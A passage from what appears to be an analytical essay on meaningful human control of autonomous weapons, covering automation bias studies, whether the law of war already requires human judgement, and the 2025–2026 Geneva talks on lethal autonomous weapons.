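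The experts preferred to look at the separate ratings, which show what needs fixing. They all rejected a minimum score, arguing that the ratings are subjective and that designers should aim as high as possible. Separate ratings help a designer compare two robots, but a fire chief, like a commander before a launch, still needs a minimum score.

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested people working with an AI agent that helped decide which patients to treat first in a simulated pandemic. They measured how much control participants felt they had (subjective control), as well as normative and moral control, which concern whether decisions comply with ethical guidelines and moral values. Participants reported a lower moral burden when the agent made the decisions alone. This may be welcome in an overworked hospital,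 but it could also mean that participants no longer felt the decisions were theirs.

### A person whose only task is to approve

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It is more of a danger when the machine is nearly always right. The driving study could show little about it, because the automation failed in every run and the drivers knew that it might.

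Medical experiments have measured the effect directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

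Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the other, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so they show how much the advice influenced people but not how well they would have done alone.

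These doctors still had to reach a diagnosis of their own. Someone who only has to click "approve" has less reason to work the case out, so there is little ground to expect that they would resist bad advice better. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and compare three people who might approve them:

| | Approves everything | Rejects one in ten at random | Examines each case |
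|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 of 950 | 95 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 86% | 94.2% |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0 | 0 | 56 points |

An organisation that looked only at correct decisions would prefer the person who approves everything, although that person adds nothing. The last row shows which person exercises judgement. To calculate it, a tester has to know which recommendations are wrong, and in practice this means planting some errors among the real cases.

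Approval can still be a form of control if the person approving has the time and means to intervene, and information that doesn't come from the machine. An organisation could also ask them to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. All of this takes time, especially when there are many approvals. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), in which eight soldiers tried a simulated mission with a robot, suggests relying more on limits set beforehand to reduce the communication needed during the mission. In laws that rely on human review, too, the presence of a reviewer is weak evidence of how many errors the reviewer would catch.

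### Testing for tracing and for people outside the car

None of these tests fully covers tracing. The driving study asked drivers whether they felt responsible, but did not measure whether anyone could trace a crash back to the decisions behind it. The cascade approach addresses tracing, but its scores are the assessors' opinions. One of the firefighting experts suggested a more objective check, which is to ask the operator what the robot will do in a particular situation, then run the situation and compare. Inspectors could put the same question to the engineer who set the car's passing distance, or to the commander who launches a munition. This would show whether they understand the system, but it is harder to test whether they understand that they must answer for what it does, because people can easily accept responsibility in a simulator where nobody gets hurt.

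These tests almost entirely omit the reasons of people outside the vehicle. *CARE-Drive* comes closest, since it tests a driving model against explicit human reasons, and engineers could include a cyclist's among them. The two studies of drivers asked only the drivers. In a simulator, a second participant could ride the motorcycle, and researchers could repeat each encounter without the motorcycle to see whether the automation behaved differently. In the 2026 study, the automation would have behaved the same way because it followed a recorded path. Only the driver could respond to the motorcyclist, and a driver could rate the car highly for understanding even as it steered straight at the motorcyclist.

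## Whether the law of war already requires human control

International humanitarian law requires commanders to consider civilians when planning an attack, and it protected civilians long before anyone built a munition that finds its own targets. If it already requires human control over such weapons, a new treaty would mostly spell out what armies must do anyway. If it doesn't, states that refuse to sign a treaty may be free to use these weapons without human control.

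Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to it, but lawyers generally hold that its main rules on attacks bind every state as customary law, though they disagree about the details. Customary law develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

### Four rules

Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would give a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy radar qualifies by its nature, but a hotel qualifies only in special circumstances, such as while troops are staying there. A soldier stops being a lawful target once he surrenders. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks,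 such as those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If a family is beside a radar, the munition's commander may therefore have to spare the radar even though it is a lawful target.

The main duties of *precaution* fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and hold back if the attack would be disproportionate. Armies must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

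Finally, Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review any new weapon they develop or buy and determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group Article 36 named itself after this provision.) Reviewers can study the munition's signal library and error rate, but they can't know who will be standing beside a radar in the valley. If the munition keeps learning after the review, they won't have examined the version that is eventually used.

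### How the rules might imply human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, argues that this law already requires human judgement whenever armies use autonomous weapons. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so human beings must carry out their legal duties. A machine can do technical tasks, but commanders and soldiers must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC also rejects the idea that the weapon "decides" to attack, because a human always decides to launch it. This last point alone requires very little human control, since somebody launches even the most autonomous weapon.

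More depends on what that person must judge. The rules apply to *attacks*, and Roff and Moyes had complained that nobody had settled what the word covers. The ICRC counts each time a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but holds that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon. It compares this to the law on landmines, under which several duties arise when soldiers lay the mine, and concedes that others define an attack differently. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must judge at launch whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole search area and the full two hours, allowing for any change he could reasonably foresee.

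Suppose six radars in the valley could match the munition's library, five of them military and one at a weather station. The munition will dive only once, but the commander needs good grounds to think that a dive at *any* of the six would be lawful. He has none for the weather station, so he must redraw the search area to exclude it or choose another weapon.

He can make such a judgement only if he can foresee what will trigger a dive and what the dive will destroy. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". If the weapon's design prevents this understanding, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful everywhere. It thinks complex swarms that rely on machine learning would probably fall into this class. A more predictable weapon can still be unlawful in some places, for example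 if it targets troop carriers where civilian vehicles could trigger it.

The need for foresight also limits what autonomous weapons can target. An enemy radar will still be a military target in two hours, but a bus that carried soldiers this morning may carry civilians this afternoon. People's status can change within seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle may look the same to a sensor as one lifting it to fire. Even governments disagree about what some gestures mean. Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it to mean a wish to negotiate. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be aimed at people without a significant risk of violating the law of war.

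Amoroso and Tamburrini add an argument based on the duty to take all feasible precautions. Testers have caused image-recognition programs to mistake school buses for ostriches, an error a human operator would easily catch. A weapon that outperforms soldiers on average may still make mistakes that a soldier would not. They therefore question whether an army that removes human judgement and supervision has met this duty.

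### The reply that the law leaves the method open

The opposing view is that these rules limit whom attackers may harm, and how much, but leave armies free to choose how they decide. No article of the Protocol mentions human control or requires a person to approve each strike. On this view, if a munition spares everyone the law protects, it makes no legal difference whether a person or a program decided when it struck.

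The United States took a similar position at the Geneva talks in 2025. The draft under discussion included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, American delegates said this was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. They noted that states interpret such phrases differently. They wanted the talks to set out the existing core rules in detail, along with practical measures to help armies follow them.

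This view is right about the text of the Protocol, but an attack's legality does not depend only on its results. A gunner who shells a village without checking what is there has made an indiscriminate attack, even if the shells happen to hit only an ammunition store. One who checks carefully and kills a family that nobody could have known about may have acted lawfully. Proportionality also depends on comparing the harm and advantage that people could expect beforehand, so somebody must have formed an expectation.

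A defender of the American position could accept this and add that a commander may base his expectation on tests and software, as pilots trust their instruments. That seems correct, but the commander needs good grounds for that trust, and he can't have any unless the weapon is predictable where he uses it. So the two sides disagree less about the judgement before launch than about what must happen afterwards.

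While the data link works, an operator who sees the munition diving at a weather station must abort the attack. If the enemy jams the link, nobody learns about the mistake in time. The Protocol does not require every weapon to have a link, and armies have long fired shells and missiles that no one can call back.

An army that could easily fit a link to an operator might still have to do so as a feasible precaution. In the invented campaign against 1,000 radars, having an operator confirm the uncertain dives reduced civilian deaths from 40 to 25, but four more pilots died. Many states interpret "feasible" in light of both military and humanitarian considerations, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that this precaution was feasible. If the operator saved no civilians, the rule would give no reason to have one. The duty of precaution can therefore require supervision in a particular operation,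 but not in every attack.

### The Martens clause

Some campaigners rely on the Martens Clause, a more general provision that the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 for cases that no treaty covers. In its modern form, it leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause, because a machine has no compassion and much of the public objects to letting machines kill.

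Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On a modest reading, it confirms that the absence of a treaty ban is not permission. It could also guide the interpretation of vague words such as "feasible". Humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law only on the most ambitious reading, under which a weapon could be illegal without breaking any other rule.

A requirement of human control would probably need that ambitious reading of the Martens Clause, and courts have shown little sign of accepting it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice described the clause as an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. Yet in the same opinion the court could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake. Since the clause did not resolve that question, it is unlikely to resolve whether a loitering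 munition must be under human control.

Public conscience is also hard to measure. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). That is some evidence of shared moral concern, but a call for new rules is weak evidence that the rules already exist. The ICRC's own legal argument doesn't depend on the clause. The ICRC set the clause aside, along with accountability and ethics, in the earlier version of its paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

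### What courts mean by "effective control"

International lawyers use "effective control" for relations between people or organisations, not for the working ability to steer or stop a machine.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, can make a military commander guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control. He must have known of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have the culprits prosecuted. The crimes must also result from his failure to control his forces properly.

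The usual test for command responsibility comes from the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal asked who had the "material ability" to prevent or punish the crimes. It convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp regardless of his formal position, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had influence in the area but no such power over the guards. On appeal in 2001, the judges rejected the prosecution's argument that substantial influence was enough.

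The other use concerns states. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own acts, such as mining Nicaraguan harbours, but not for the contras' violations of the law of war. Even American help in choosing targets and planning operations was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred.

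| | What is under control | What the controller must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| A commander's effective control, in law | Troops | Prevent or punish their crimes |
| A state's effective control, in law | An armed group's operations | Direct the operation in which a violation occurs |
| Effective control in the ordinary sense | A machine | Make it do what the controller wants, and correct or stop it |
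| Meaningful human control | A machine together with the people who use it | Keep it responsive to moral reasons, with someone who understands it and can answer for it |

Neither legal test fits a machine well. A commander may be able to stop a munition, but he can't punish it or hand it to a prosecutor. More importantly, Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no knowledge or intentions.

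The Nicaragua test is rarely needed when a state's own soldiers launch the weapon, because a state is already responsible for what its armed forces do. The test could matter if a state gave a rebel group munitions with the signal library already installed. Under the 1986 test, supplying the weapons and choosing the types of target would probably not make the state responsible for a particular unlawful strike.

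A commander can pass the Čelebići test and still lack meaningful control. Suppose he has complete authority over the crew that launches a munition, including the power to have them court-martialled, but nobody in the unit knows that the munition mistakes weather radars for military ones. When it dives at a weather station, he has effective control over the crew in the legal sense, but he lacks meaningful control over the weapon because nobody in the unit understood what it would do. Article 28 doesn't make him liable, since the crew made an honest mistake and no subordinate committed a crime for which he could answer.

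A prosecutor could instead accuse the commander of committing the crime himself. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect this to fail in some cases, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge and the commander could plead that he could not have predicted the error. Programmers, manufacturers and weapons reviewers could point to their limited roles or argue that testing for every battlefield is impossible. The state might still have to pay compensation, but Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this cannot replace criminal punishment, because punishment condemns a wrong and compensation only repairs damage.

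Tan describes a similar uncertainty when the commander knows his weapons well. In one example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones hunt them one by one. If a strike then breaks the law, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

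### What governments say in 2026

Governments agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2019, the group of governmental experts (GGE) that discusses these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) affirmed that human judgement is "essential" to ensure lawful use. That wording leaves open whether human judgement is itself a legal duty or just the only practical way to comply with other duties.

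Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters that the United States and Russia, among others, oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. Other states see a gap in accountability, because the law places obligations on states and individuals but none on machines, and they fear that nobody will be answerable. The United States and Russia can reply that the law addresses people, who remain bound by it however autonomous their weapons become.

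The drafts give mixed evidence on whether human control is already a legal duty. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' working draft of December 2025 on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), includes ensuring context-appropriate human judgement and control in a list of things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". This suggests that the drafters did not regard it as an existing obligation. But the same list includes legal reviews of new weapons, which Article 36 already obliges every party to the Protocol to carry out, so being on the list is weak evidence that a duty is new.

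Türkiye stated its interpretation of the text in September 2026, shortly before the experts adopted the final version. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye takes the word "must" in the text to restate only the obligations that each state already has, and it does not accept that these passages reflect settled custom.

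The ICRC could agree that the references add nothing, since in its view existing law already requires human judgement. Türkiye's refusal to recognise the "must" passages as customary law matters more, because it allows a state outside the Protocol to accept the text and still deny, for example, that it has to review new weapons as Article 36 requires.

The American commitment to "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a policy that the US government can change without changing the law. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in January 2023. Tan explains that it doesn't require operators to be in constant control.

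On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he worried a rapid revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

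In its targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon anticipates a time when the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe present practice, but the Pentagon would be unlikely to plan for completely autonomous systems if it thought the law required a human in the loop.

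### Where existing law stops

Existing law supports a fairly demanding requirement for human control up to the moment of launch. People must judge whether the strikes a weapon might carry out would be lawful, and they can do so only if they understand the weapon and have set limits on where, when and what it can strike. The law also partly settles whose reasons count, because attackers must weigh civilians' lives whether or not they care about them.

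The law of war offers much less support for a general duty to supervise the weapon after launch or to have a person confirm each dive. No rule clearly requires, as the tracing condition does, a single person who both understands the weapon and knows that they must answer for it. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" can be a large staff, and what they know may be spread among them. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target might oblige the commander to ask the programmers about weather radars, but it would not make him responsible for a fault that nobody could have discovered.

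Even the ICRC doesn't claim that existing law covers everything it wants. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, and describes both as additions to existing law. States also haven't settled what existing law already forbids. After the review conference of November 2026, its president said that the next two years of talks would clarify which weapons the law of war prohibits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

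A commander who plans carefully, launches a predictable munition and then loses the data link has probably not broken the law of war if the munition kills a shepherd nobody could have expected to be there.

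## Whether a treaty could require meaningful human control

Governments that wanted to protect the shepherd better than existing law does could prohibit attacks by a munition once its data link fails, or require commanders to keep it away from grazing land. A treaty that simply ordered commanders to keep the munition under meaningful human control would be much harder to write, because soldiers must be able to follow a rule and other governments must be able to check that they did. Governments disagree about the moral reasons that tracking depends on, and inspectors cannot see what a person understands, which is what tracing depends on.

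Drafters would therefore have to translate both conditions into duties such as time limits, tests and training. An army could perform every duty and still lack meaningful human control.

### Is the phrase too vague?

When a rule is unclear, governments can't be sure they are obeying it, and those that want to evade it can choose whichever reading suits them. American delegates made a similar complaint at the Geneva talks in 2025.

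The law of war already contains vague words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which no treaty quantifies. But lawyers who disagree about whether harm was excessive agree that they are comparing civilian losses with military advantage. Governments don't yet agree on what to assess when they judge human control. One government may have in mind an operator who approves each dive, another the engineers who tested the munition, and another the commander who chose the valley. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that the consensus extends no further.

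Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase's vagueness had helped it gain support. People who disagreed about banning autonomous weapons could all endorse it by reading their own positions into it. But a state might read it in a way that weakened the protections civilians already have. For example, an army might claim that a strike was acceptable because an operator had approved it, whether or not the operator could tell whom it would kill. Crootof proposed the existing law of war as a floor, so that no reading of the phrase could require less than that law does.

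This is a sensible rule of interpretation, but it settles only the minimum. Existing law supports human judgement before launch much more clearly than supervision afterwards, so states that want supervision have to agree to more than the minimum. The minimum could also constrain campaigners, because requiring an operator's approval would be hard to reconcile with the duty to take precautions if it led to more civilian deaths in some kind of mission.

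Amoroso and Tamburrini also see a use for what they call "constructive ambiguity". People can grasp the idea of human control without technical knowledge, and it lets diplomats put off the question of what makes a weapon autonomous, which has proved hard to answer. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher level intent", which no existing or foreseeable weapon does. The American definition covers any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself after activation, and arguably includes landmines. A treaty based on the British definition would regulate nothing for now, while one based on the American definition would need different rules for very different weapons.

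### Checking compliance

A treaty requiring an operator to approve every dive would be hard to verify. An army could fly the same munition with or without an operator, and nobody who examined the wreckage could tell which. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention a real weapon of this kind, the British Brimstone missile, which meets the American definition of autonomy in one of its operating modes. Arms inspectors can count missiles and launchers, but a change of mode may involve only software. Public reports are not much help either, because they don't always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

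Records might help. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each engagement and deposit with a treaty organisation a short code computed from it. If investigators later asked for the record, the code would show whether anybody had altered it. Sampling would then work well. If an army left the operator out of 5 per cent of its attacks, and inspectors examined 50 records at random, the chance that they would find at least one violation is about

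1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Genuine records would be hard to get. In September 2026 Türkiye's delegate told the Geneva talks that nothing in their report should require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Even a genuine record may show only that somebody pressed "approve", so a person who approves everything would always pass an inspection based on such records.

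Other rules are easier to check. Inspectors could test-fly a sample of munitions to find out how long they can search, or whether they destroy themselves on time. But much of the law of war works without inspectors. Armies train officers to judge proportionality, and prosecutors can question those judgements afterwards, even though nobody audits every one. A rule on human control could work the same way, although governments would trust one another less to follow it than a rule inspectors could check.

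### The time an operator needs

The speed of combat is a problem mainly for rules that require a person to approve each attack. Suppose eight missiles are approaching a ship together at 600 metres a second, and the ship's radar first detects them 18 kilometres away. The crew has 30 seconds to respond. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the ship can fire at three missiles at most, even ignoring its own missiles' flight time. A navy will not accept a treaty that leaves its ship undefended against the other five.

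The loitering munition leaves much more time for human review than missile defence does. It can circle for another ten seconds while an operator looks at a picture, though an enemy crew that notices it may switch off the radar and escape. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to treat missile defence differently, but a weak reason to exempt every autonomous weapon.

Weak verification makes this problem worse. An army that believes its rival has secretly removed its operators may remove its own to keep up, even if both would rather keep them. Limits that people set before launch cause less delay, so they are easier for governments to accept, but they are less useful when the situation changes.

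### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose varying the required control with the weapon and its use, because they think a uniform rule would be either too strict or too lax. Two Israeli weapons, Iron Dome and the Harpy NG, both meet the American definition of autonomy. Iron Dome shoots down rockets, and nobody has challenged its autonomous functions at international talks. The Harpy NG is a loitering munition that can search for radars for up to nine hours without an operator, and has little ability to tell what else is near them.

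Whatever the weapon, they want people to keep three roles:

- As a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents a malfunction or a mistake by the machine from becoming an attack on civilians.
- As an *accountability attractor*, a person is in a position to be held legally responsible if the attack breaks the law.
- As a *moral agency enactor*, a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

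These match three of Davidovic's purposes: safety, responsibility and dignity. To say how much control each weapon needs, they adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most human control to least:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
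4. Software selects and attacks targets, but a human supervises and can veto an attack.
5. Software selects and attacks targets without any human involvement after activation.

The higher levels of human control would apply by default, because nobody can be sure how these weapons will behave in a surprising environment. States could make exceptions for particular weapons and uses only if they agreed by consensus that less control would still preserve all three roles of human control. If–then rules would determine the level of control required from the facts about a mission.

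Here is an invented rule of this kind for loitering munitions. An operator may supervise the munition at level 4 if it attacks only objects that are military by nature, no civilians are likely to enter the search area, and the search ends within 20 minutes of the last human check. Otherwise, a human must choose each target, at level 2 or above.

The flight over the valley fails two of the conditions because there is a village and the search lasts two hours. The munition would have to report the radars it detects and wait for the operator to choose one. The operator would act as a fail-safe, since with a camera and a map they could notice that one signal comes from a weather station. They would also make a decision about that particular strike, which somebody could later ask them to justify. If the enemy jams the link, the munition must not attack.

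Because of that last consequence, enemy crews would soon learn to jam every link they could, and the munition would be useless where the army most wanted it. A government might accept this in a valley with a village in it but not over open sea. The model lets states make this distinction, which is its main advantage over a single demand for "meaningful" control.

The rule also gives soldiers something they can follow, because an officer can find out how long a search will last more easily than whether a system responds to the relevant moral reasons. But the rule only approximates what matters, since an operator at level 2 may still choose badly or have no time to think. If exceptions require consensus, a single state can block any of them. That would protect the strict default once it was in force, but would also give states with many autonomous weapons a reason never to accept it.

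### "Context-appropriate" control

Drafts from the Geneva talks have avoided the word "meaningful" and used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. This wording allows the required level of control to vary, as Amoroso and Tamburrini want, but does not set a level for any weapon. Campaigners noticed the change, and the list of side events for the September 2026 session from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes one on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

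The phrase has also lost some of its force. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft of November 2024 would have prohibited states from employing weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In the draft of 18 December 2025 by the CCW GGE on LAWS, such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, and states "should" ensure it. The draft names five kinds of measure, and leaves room for others:

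- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command. A human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including by learning in real time.
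- People can deactivate it in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects, to make harm to civilians less likely.

Separate paragraphs forbid the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons and of any weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

The commander in the valley could comply with most of this fairly easily. He has set a time limit and a search area, the munition attacks one type of target, and it dives only once. He would have to make sure that it can't add signals to its library in flight. It needs no abort link if it destroys itself after two hours, because the "and/or" requires only one of the two. He would still have to find out about the weather station to adequately anticipate the effects. If he did, and the enemy then jammed the link, the munition could keep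 searching, whereas the invented rule would stop it.

Other governments and groups wanted a stricter text. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported on a January meeting with observers, such as campaigners and states outside the Convention. Some wanted the text to require human judgement and control over the critical functions at all times. Some worried that the word "significantly" would let a weapon make smaller changes to its own mission. Others objected that the text recommended legal reviews, testing and training but did not require them.

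### The last week of the talks

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted their report by consensus on the last night. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a transcript of a later preparatory meeting, at which Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, described the report. He said it includes a requirement of control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise that control. The report is not binding, and it does not say whether the "instrument" it describes should be a treaty.

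Human Rights Watch described the final text as significantly watered down. Its account and the chair's explanations show how the report differs from the December draft:

| | Draft of December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law that human control must secure | International law, in particular the law of war | The law of war, or in the chair's words the law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | No reference |
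| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | Dropped in the draft of 3 September |
| Capabilities and effects of the weapon | States should ensure that people understand them | States should ensure that people *can* understand them |

Human Rights Watch adds that the final text omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Observers had already complained in January that the December draft had dropped earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Some of it evidently came back during 2026, since delegates in the final session were again arguing about "predictable" and "explainable". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate said that the words have separate technical meanings, and that a weapon needs to be predictable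 and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said he removed the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He suggested that states could return to the paragraph in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

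Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* gives some independent support, describing American and Russian opposition during the final night and reporting that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement in particular. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. These accounts do not show who asked for each cut.

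At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate agreed that human control is important for complying with the law of war, but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods. He also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If every state chooses its own form of control, a treaty that requires control adds little to what states would have done anyway.

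### Which weapons the report covers

A requirement of human control applies only to the weapons that the text describes. Paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and technological components capable of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with fatal results, while its operator does nothing. The chair put on record that "capable" is the decisive word, and that a weapon's purpose or primary function doesn't matter. A defensive battery that can kill an aircraft's crew, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, would therefore seem to qualify even if its owner bought it to stop missiles.

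The components may belong to a large network. The lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text refers to a combination "operating together". The new wording might cover a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which the old wording would have excluded because the battery could fire without it. The chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts this and thinks states may now have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon.

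A weapon is also excluded if the people who plan or carry out the attack have themselves determined the target or a "specific group of targets". The chair gave the example of a particular formation that they have identified. Specifying only a class of targets and leaving the choice among them to the weapon does not exclude the weapon. The munition in the valley is therefore covered, because it will attack any radar that matches its library.

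Tan's drone swarm, which pursues a tank formation that has scattered since scouts saw it, is a harder case. Because people identified the formation, the swarm might fall outside the description even though each drone finds its own tank. One delegation defended this kind of exclusion in a United Nations transcript, arguing that a human has already made the critical judgement by determining the target. It objected to a draft that would also have taken the moment of engagement into account. But that moment matters because a family might take shelter behind a tank after the scouts have left.

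### The wording against the philosophical conditions

The measures in the December draft support tracking mainly by changing the conditions in which the weapon operates. Limits on place, time and targets reduce the number of situations in which the munition would fail to respond to a good reason to hold back. The ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit also helps. But no measure requires the munition to behave differently when a civilian is beside a radar, if the commander has kept the expected harm within the law.

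The references to ethics would have covered moral reasons that the law leaves out. If a ceasefire will begin in an hour, it may still be lawful to kill an enemy radar crew now, though there is an obvious moral reason to wait. Under the December draft, the people in command should give that reason due regard. Without the references to ethics, the text gives them no separate duty to consider it. The text may still protect civilians adequately, because the law of war contains most of the strongest reasons to spare them.

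The December draft does more to satisfy the tracing condition than one might expect from a diplomatic text. It calls for testing, for training that covers the weapon's limitations, and for displays that people can understand, and it provides that states "must" ensure individual accountability. An army that followed it would probably have told the commander about the weather radars. But the draft places these duties on the state and its chain of command, and does not require any one person both to understand the weapon and to know that they must answer for it.

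The September text repeats a weakness of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 definition. The chair said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text now requires only that people *can* understand the weapon. This is close to the definition's "in a position to understand", and a commander who throws away the briefing would satisfy it. The text also drops traceability, which may matter more. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation defended human control as necessary for determining who is legally responsible for a violation. Investigators can hardly determine responsibility if nobody can reconstruct why the munition dived.

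The text does not let an army decide that only its own commanders count. The law of war requires the army to take account of civilians, and the December measures are meant to make harm to them less likely. The text is less clear about enemy soldiers. A restriction to "military objects" could, read literally, rule out attacks on people, but some observers still asked for an explicit ban on weapons that target people, so they evidently did not rely on that reading.

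The draft protects civilians but gives them no say. It requires states to investigate possible violations through internal mechanisms, but does not require them to tell the family of a civilian who was killed what they find.

### The conference of November 2026

The report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. Support for a treaty had grown before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties, or about 55 per cent.

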